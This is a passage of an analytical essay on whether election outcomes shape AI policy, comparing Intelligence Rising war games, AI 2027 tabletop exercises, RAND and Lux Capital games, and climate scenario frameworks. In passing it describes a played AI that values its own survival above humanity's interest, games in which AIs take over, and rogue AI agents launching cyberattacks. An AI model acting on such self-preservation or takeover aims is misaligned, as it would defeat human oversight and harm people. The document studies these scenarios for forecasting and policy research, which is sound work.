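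McGuire then lists ways voters would notice AI's effects. It could take their jobs, help criminals hack secure software or engineer a virus, let the government analyse purchased data on every citizen without a warrant, and decide who wins a war. Among voters, 26 per cent feel positive about AI and 46 per cent feel negative, and McGuire thinks personal experience will turn this dislike into political pressure. He considers near-zero regulation and a "draconian pause" equally unsustainable. He also thinks that the longer politicians wait, the more likely they are to write bad rules in a crisis.

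The arithmetic is right, since eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256 and take 32 months, roughly the time from spring 2026 to November 2028. But his forecast depends on how much AI disrupts people's lives, and a model that scores 250 times higher on some measure won't necessarily cause 250 times as much disruption. The midterms were an early test, and AI had not yet overtaken older concerns. In an October survey by the Pew Research Center that Zhou cites, 84 per cent of registered voters treated the economy as a top consideration, against 44 per cent for AI. AI was still a top consideration for many voters, and two years remain before the November 2028 election.

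McGuire's argument doesn't show that the winner of the 2028 election will matter. An issue can dominate a campaign while the candidates largely agree on it, as they do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Axios expects anti-AI candidates to emerge in both parties, which would make the primaries more informative than the general election. McGuire's causal story begins with capabilities, as defenders of technical axes would want, but he also says that substantial changes are coming and "the only question is what they will look like". Capabilities could make voters demand a policy without determining which one they get, and the election would decide that only if the candidates offered different policies.

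### One country and one turnover

The change of government in January 2025 can't show how much of the difference in AI policy came from the president's party, because the president and the circumstances changed at about the same time. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American officials and investors. Other comparisons hold some of these factors constant.

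| Comparison | Party | Person | Events | Difference in policy or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden in 2024, Trump in 2025 | Changed | Changed | Changed somewhat | Reporting duty and diffusion rule removed |
| Trump in 2025, Trump in late 2026 | Same | Same | Changed greatly | Voluntary audits and talks with China added |
| Trump, Rogers in September 2026 | Same | Different | Same | One dismissed the warnings, the other wanted a slowdown |

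The repeal of Biden's order is the best evidence that the governing party affects AI policy, because the Republican platform had promised it and another Republican would probably have kept the promise. The H200 sales look more like Trump's own decision, since members of both parties in Congress objected to them. The comparison with Rogers is imperfect, because a candidate in a swing state has different incentives from a president who can't run again.

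Britain's experience is a reason not to read too much into the American reversals. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, a shift to the left rather than the right. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the name of its American counterpart. Two governments with opposing politics made similar changes, which suggests that something besides party influenced them. But the changes weren't independent. British ministers wanted good relations with Trump and may have chosen the name partly to please him, in which case an American election affected British policy.

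If one president's policy can vary as much as Trump's did when he changed course in 2026, knowing who won an election is less useful for predicting policy than it seems. But the change also shows that it is a poor assumption to treat an actor's policy as fixed, even between elections. A scenario author who held Trump's 2025 policy constant would have missed the Accord and the dialogue with China.

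The two kinds of political variable changed separately here as well. Rogers said that a warning had changed his mind, and if he meant it, his beliefs shifted without an election. Trump's policy changed more than his stated beliefs did. On the day he signed the Accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI. An exercise that recorded only his policy would show an ideological change that would not appear in a record of his speeches alone.

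The 2028 election will add a second change of American president whoever wins, because Trump can't be elected again. A Democratic successor would again change both the president and the party. A Republican successor would change only the president, a comparison that has been missing so far. If that Republican kept the auditors and the talks with China, it would be some evidence that incidents and rivalry mattered more than Trump.

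## What happens when politics is put into the exercise

There has been only one change of president since AI became a major concern of American policy, but players can go through two in an afternoon's game. The AI game Intelligence Rising includes presidential elections, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what its facilitators saw in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

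### How the game handles elections

Players usually form four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses which AI research to pursue and can take two policy actions it invents. The teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and the facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

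Every two turns, the facilitator rolls dice to decide who wins the American presidency. The odds depend on conditions such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the economy. The players on the American team stay the same, but if the other party wins, they have to play a president with different views. Congress has a smaller role. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court.

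An earlier version of the game apparently had no election rule. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 trial events. Most games covered between 4 and 16 years, and the roles included heads of government. Players could do whatever they liked. The paper lists 21 topics that came up, including religion, social robots and talent poaching, but not elections. Elections were one of the twelve recurring themes in the later games, which had the rule.

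The list of 21 topics isn't exhaustive, so some of the early players may have held an election. But the comparison suggests that players seldom introduce elections, even when they are free to. A designer who wants to know how turnover affects AI policy probably has to write it into the rules.

### What the facilitators saw

In these games, elections affected AI policy much more than AI affected elections. AI was a campaign issue as early as the first or second turn, but it decided a presidential election in only a few games, near the end. The elections still had a large effect on AI legislation. In *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, AI affects elections more than elections affect AI policy. So far, the 2026 midterms look more like the games, because AI mattered less to voters than the economy but the result may still lead to an AI law.

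Elections also distracted the American team, which sometimes used its actions before a presidential election only to improve its party's chances. A team has four policy actions between elections, so a whole turn spent on the campaign uses up half of them. A scenario that treats the government as a fixed actor leaves out this loss, which occurs even if the president is re-elected.

When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during a game, the new president usually abandoned the previous strategy in the next turn. Other countries could no longer rely on American agreements, and these games tended to "end badly for the world". The disruption was sometimes worse late in the game, if AI had become a major political issue by then. Ross Gruetzemacher repeated the point in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. He said the race was "very sensitive to changes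 of power in the United States", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

China, by contrast, behaved consistently and typically took more care over safety than the United States did. The rules may explain part of this difference. The American government faces an election every four years, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no equivalent roll for a change of leader in Beijing. Because the game apparently varies the leadership of only one country, it can't show which political system is more stable.

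### Politics or the players' beliefs about it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give counts for any of these findings. They write that something happened "usually" or "sometimes", so a reader can't tell how many Republican victories they saw or how many agreements collapsed afterwards. The facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the others they relied on memory and, in some cases, on a report written for the client.

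The three facilitators had helped design the game and also co-wrote the paper. To pool their recollections, each listed answers to the same three questions before hearing the others, which gave them a chance to disagree. They then sorted the answers into groups. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none of the games, led the session. But the facilitators had been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be.

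The dice also make it hard to separate the effects of turnover from those of other problems. Unrest and a weak economy affect the election roll, presumably by hurting the governing party's chances, so the presidency would change hands more often in games that were already going badly. Some of those games might have ended just as badly if the president had stayed.

The facilitators may also have had few chances to see a Republican president give way to a Democrat. All but four of the games took place after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. If each of those 39 games started with a Democrat in office and had two elections with even odds, a Democrat would give way to a Republican in three-quarters of them, or about 29, and a Republican to a Democrat in a quarter, or about 10. Ten games are still enough to notice a pattern, but the paper doesn't discuss what happened when a Republican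 lost. Perhaps any change of party upsets agreements, and the facilitators mostly saw changes from a Democrat to a Republican.

An even bigger problem is that once the dice have decided which party wins, the players decide what a Republican president does. Few of them were likely to be Republicans. All five conference games were at effective altruism conferences, and most other groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Twenty-one of the 43 games were in Britain, eight were online, and only seven were in the United States. By 2021 these players had seen Trump leave the nuclear deal with Iran and the INF Treaty. If they expected the next Republican president to do the same, they would have played the part that way, and the facilitator would have recorded another broken agreement.

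Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players were not good at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The disruption caused by a Republican victory typically depended on how the players portrayed the new president. They take this variation as a sign that nobody knows what such a president would do. That may be right, but the portrayals would also vary if the players were simply guessing.

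There is some evidence that role-play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both forecast very badly when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position, but groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other did much better. Avin and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people given identical data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role. A player told to be a Republican president may therefore exaggerate whatever seems typical of one.

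The last of the 43 games took place before Trump won the 2024 election, so later events offer a partial test of the pattern the facilitators had seen. Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order and his later rejection of global governance fit that pattern, but the voluntary audits and the dialogue with China fit it less well. Gruetzemacher had allowed for some of this when he told Axios that safety can sometimes still be a priority if governments treat it as part of national security.

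Recruiting players from across the political spectrum would help to separate the effects of politics from the players' beliefs about it. In 2024 Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, ran five exercises about an authoritarian candidate winning the presidency. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, and some had served in Trump's first administration. The forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* presents these exercises as an example for people preparing for advanced AI. The organisers of Intelligence Rising could recruit in the same way and have former officials play their own party's president. If agreements still collapsed after a Republican victory, the players' hostility to Republicans would no longer be a likely explanation.

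The facilitator could also give the incoming president a written brief that opposes the last agreement but doesn't mention a party. Half the groups, chosen at random, would get this brief, and the rest would get one friendlier to the agreement. This would test the effect of ideology without asking players to imitate a party they may dislike.

### What elections did not change

Several of the facilitators' observations support the view that technology and competition matter more than who governs. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI a chance to delay it for safety. No team accepted, even though many of the players worried about AI risk in real life. The deploying team was often a company, so this is better evidence about competition than about presidents. But if no team accepts the offer under any government, an election shortly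 beforehand would not change the decision.

The ending also depended heavily on luck. Even if every party had kept an agreement to slow down until the AI was safe, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide how the story ended. The roll represented the difficulty of making the AI safe and of governing it globally. An election could affect how well prepared the world was for the roll but couldn't guarantee a good result.

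Agreements often failed for reasons other than elections. Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research cheated. The evidence that elections destroy such deals must therefore come from a handful of games at most. Sometimes the same government took strong action on safety early in the game and later turned to other goals.

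The designers also learned that they could leave out most political actors. In the early, unstructured games, they added teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had the authority to regulate it directly. These teams had few useful moves and generally made little difference to the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use this to defend the small number of players, though they think a bigger exercise should include more.

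This is a good reason to leave out elections in countries with little control over AI. A Dutch election, for example, might matter only through chip-making equipment. The reason doesn't apply to American elections, because the president has the authority to regulate the leading companies and a large say over who can buy their chips.

### Games in which the designers choose the government

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises too, based on *AI 2027*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, took part in one with about a dozen people. Adler played the AI, two others played the US president and his chief of staff, and another represented the entire AI safety movement. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI capabilities improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

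Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. He got a character that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Dice therefore decided the AI's alignment and the speed of progress was fixed, while the president's policy depended on who played the president. Adler's account doesn't mention an election, which is reasonable for a game that moves a few months at a time. But the president's ideology still varies with the player, and unless the organisers record each player's political beliefs, nobody can tell afterwards how much those beliefs affected the result.

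Two other games came closer to using a government's beliefs as an axis, and one player took part in both. The first resembled *Plan A*. The American government was much more competent, and more worried about AI, than the players thought realistic, and it led an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it refused to accept American dominance in AI. The other governments and the companies behaved as the players expected they would in reality, and the AIs won easily.

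The player thought China lost because it had so little to bargain with. The United States had far more computing power and more international influence. When America proposes a pause, China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because it would probably lose the race otherwise. When China proposes one, an American government that isn't worried about AI takeover can refuse and keep its lead. China couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

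If this is right, how much a country's politics matters depends on its AI capabilities. The leading country's beliefs can make a pause possible or impossible, while a government that is behind can do little, even with good intentions. A scenario author could give American politics more attention than Chinese politics, as long as the United States stays ahead.

But each game was played only once. If each result had been a coin toss, the humans would still have had a one in four chance of winning the first and losing the second. The games also differed in more than the president's beliefs. A different government was competent and worried in each game, and the AI player drew the AI's goals at random from a range that included both friendly and hostile ones. "Optimal China" began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and Kokotajlo thought China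 could have played more aggressively.

A proper comparison would repeat the same game many times with four combinations of governments: both worried, neither worried, only the American one worried, and only the Chinese one worried. Competence, the starting date and the AI's goals would have to stay the same.

RAND's exercises assign players to government offices but don't specify the officeholders' politics. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour game in which rogue AI agents launch a massive cyberattack. Participants play senior members of the National Security Council and represent the interests of their office, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The second turn takes place about a week after the first, so an election would rarely be relevant.

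Ideology could matter even within a week. The players preferred very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted better ways of identifying the attacker, but a president who already distrusted China might not wait for the evidence. The players only made recommendations to the president, and the exercise ended before anyone found out whether the president accepted them.

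A game can leave out elections and still make decisions politically difficult. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise that RAND Europe ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI company. That support made it harder to respond when criminals began using the company's model for cyberattacks, because any action against it meant admitting a failure and harming a national champion.

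*No Man's Land*, a game from the American venture capital firm Lux Capital, begins with a television comedian called Chuck Branner winning the presidency after promising to replace every federal employee with AI and then fire himself. Eight players take the parts of five AI company heads, a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official, and have to deal with a president whose beliefs they didn't choose. The firm first ran the game in February 2024 for a group of officers, politicians and executives. Its designer, Danny Crichton, later remarked that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had arrived a year afterwards with the same aim as Branner.

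Crichton meant Branner partly as a joke, and one lucky resemblance doesn't make the game a good forecast. But Branner's programme has little to do with racing China or preventing an AI takeover, which motivate most presidents in technical scenarios. Starting from an unusual political belief led Crichton to a use of AI that those scenarios mostly overlook.

| Exercise | Time covered | Who governs the United States | How that can change |
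|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Two years a turn | A president from either party | Dice roll every four years |
| AI Futures Project, as played by Adler | A few months a round | A president with the player's own approach | No election mentioned |
| Smith and colleagues | About a week | An unspecified president, advised by the players | It can't |
| Lux Capital | The comedian's term | A president elected to automate the government | The starting point is a change of president |

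### How climate researchers separated policy from everything else

Climate researchers have argued for longer about whether to put politics into scenarios. In 2014, a group of them published a new framework in a series of papers in the journal *Climatic Change*. One purpose, according to *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Ebi, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), was to study how far policies could reduce the risks of climate change, and at what cost. To measure what a policy achieves, researchers need a scenario without that policy for comparison.

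The framework therefore keeps new climate policies out of its five basic stories about society, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The pathways differ in population, economic growth, inequality, technology and cooperation between countries. In a paper from the same series, van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014) describe a matrix in which researchers combine the pathways with different levels of future warming.

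They then add policy as a separate layer. In a paper on these "shared climate policy assumptions", Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) point out that any scenario about climate policy has to assume something about policy, and that the assumption can change the scenario a great deal. If every team makes its own assumption without stating it, readers can't tell whether two results differ because of the economics or the politics. They therefore made policy a third dimension of the matrix, and wanted a common set of assumptions that would be relevant to policymakers and varied enough to cover the range of possible futures.

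Keywan Riahi and colleagues put this into practice in a 2017 paper by pairing each pathway with an assumption about how soon countries would start working together to cut emissions. In two of the pathways, every region cooperates from 2020. In the pathway with resurgent nationalism and regional conflict, richer regions join between 2020 and 2040 and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050. Under these assumptions, none of the economic models could produce a scenario that kept warming to about 2°C in the nationalist pathway, although they could in others.

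The policy layer still leaves out a lot of politics, because it specifies which policies governments adopt but not who adopts them or whether the next government keeps them. The optimistic pathways assumed that countries would begin cooperating in 2020, which they did not. In 2021, Wei Peng and colleagues argued in *Nature* that climate policy models needed to represent people and political systems more realistically. Modelers tended to look for the cheapest way to cut emissions, such as a uniform carbon price, whereas politicians often prefer subsidies and regulations whose costs voters are less likely to notice. Peng's co-authors included Jae Edmonds, Stéphane Hallegatte and Detlef van Vuuren, who had helped design the layer seven years earlier.

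Frances Moore and colleagues went further in a 2022 paper in *Nature*, which made policy a result of the model instead of an assumption. In their model, people's opinions about climate policy spread through social networks and respond to the weather they experience. Governments respond to those opinions, more quickly in some runs than in others. Their policies change emissions and the cost of clean technology, which affect later opinions and policies.

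Moore and colleagues used past data to narrow the range of some settings, then ran the model 100,000 times. The results fell into five groups, with warming by 2100 ranging from 1.8°C to 3.6°C above the 1880–1910 average. Three things were especially important in explaining the differences: how people perceive climate change, how cheap and effective the technology becomes, and how responsive political institutions are. Politics affected the results, and opinion could vary as an outcome, but the model contains no parties or elections.

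AI researchers could borrow the separate layer fairly easily. Several groups could agree on three or four American governments, defined by their beliefs about China, regulation and the risks of AI. Each group could then run its own technical scenarios under all of them. Readers could compare the results and see whether a change of government alters which policy ranks first.

A model like Moore's would be much harder to build for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming, so a climate modeller can estimate how much warming a policy would lead to. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a six-month pause would reduce the chance of losing control of AI. A model could still show how opinion affects policy, but its last step, from policy to catastrophe, would be largely guesswork.

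The two layers are also harder to separate for AI than for climate. Economies grew for a long time without climate policies, so it makes sense to imagine one growing for decades without new ones. But the speed of AI progress already depends on export controls, government contracts and permits for data centres, so a baseline without AI policy would leave out some of the causes of the progress it was meant to describe.

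Other differences make elections more important for AI than for the climate. The climate pathways run to 2100, through about twenty American presidential elections, and the United States produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so no single American election is likely to have much effect on the temperature at the end of the century. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and the most important decisions about AI could fall within one or two presidential terms.
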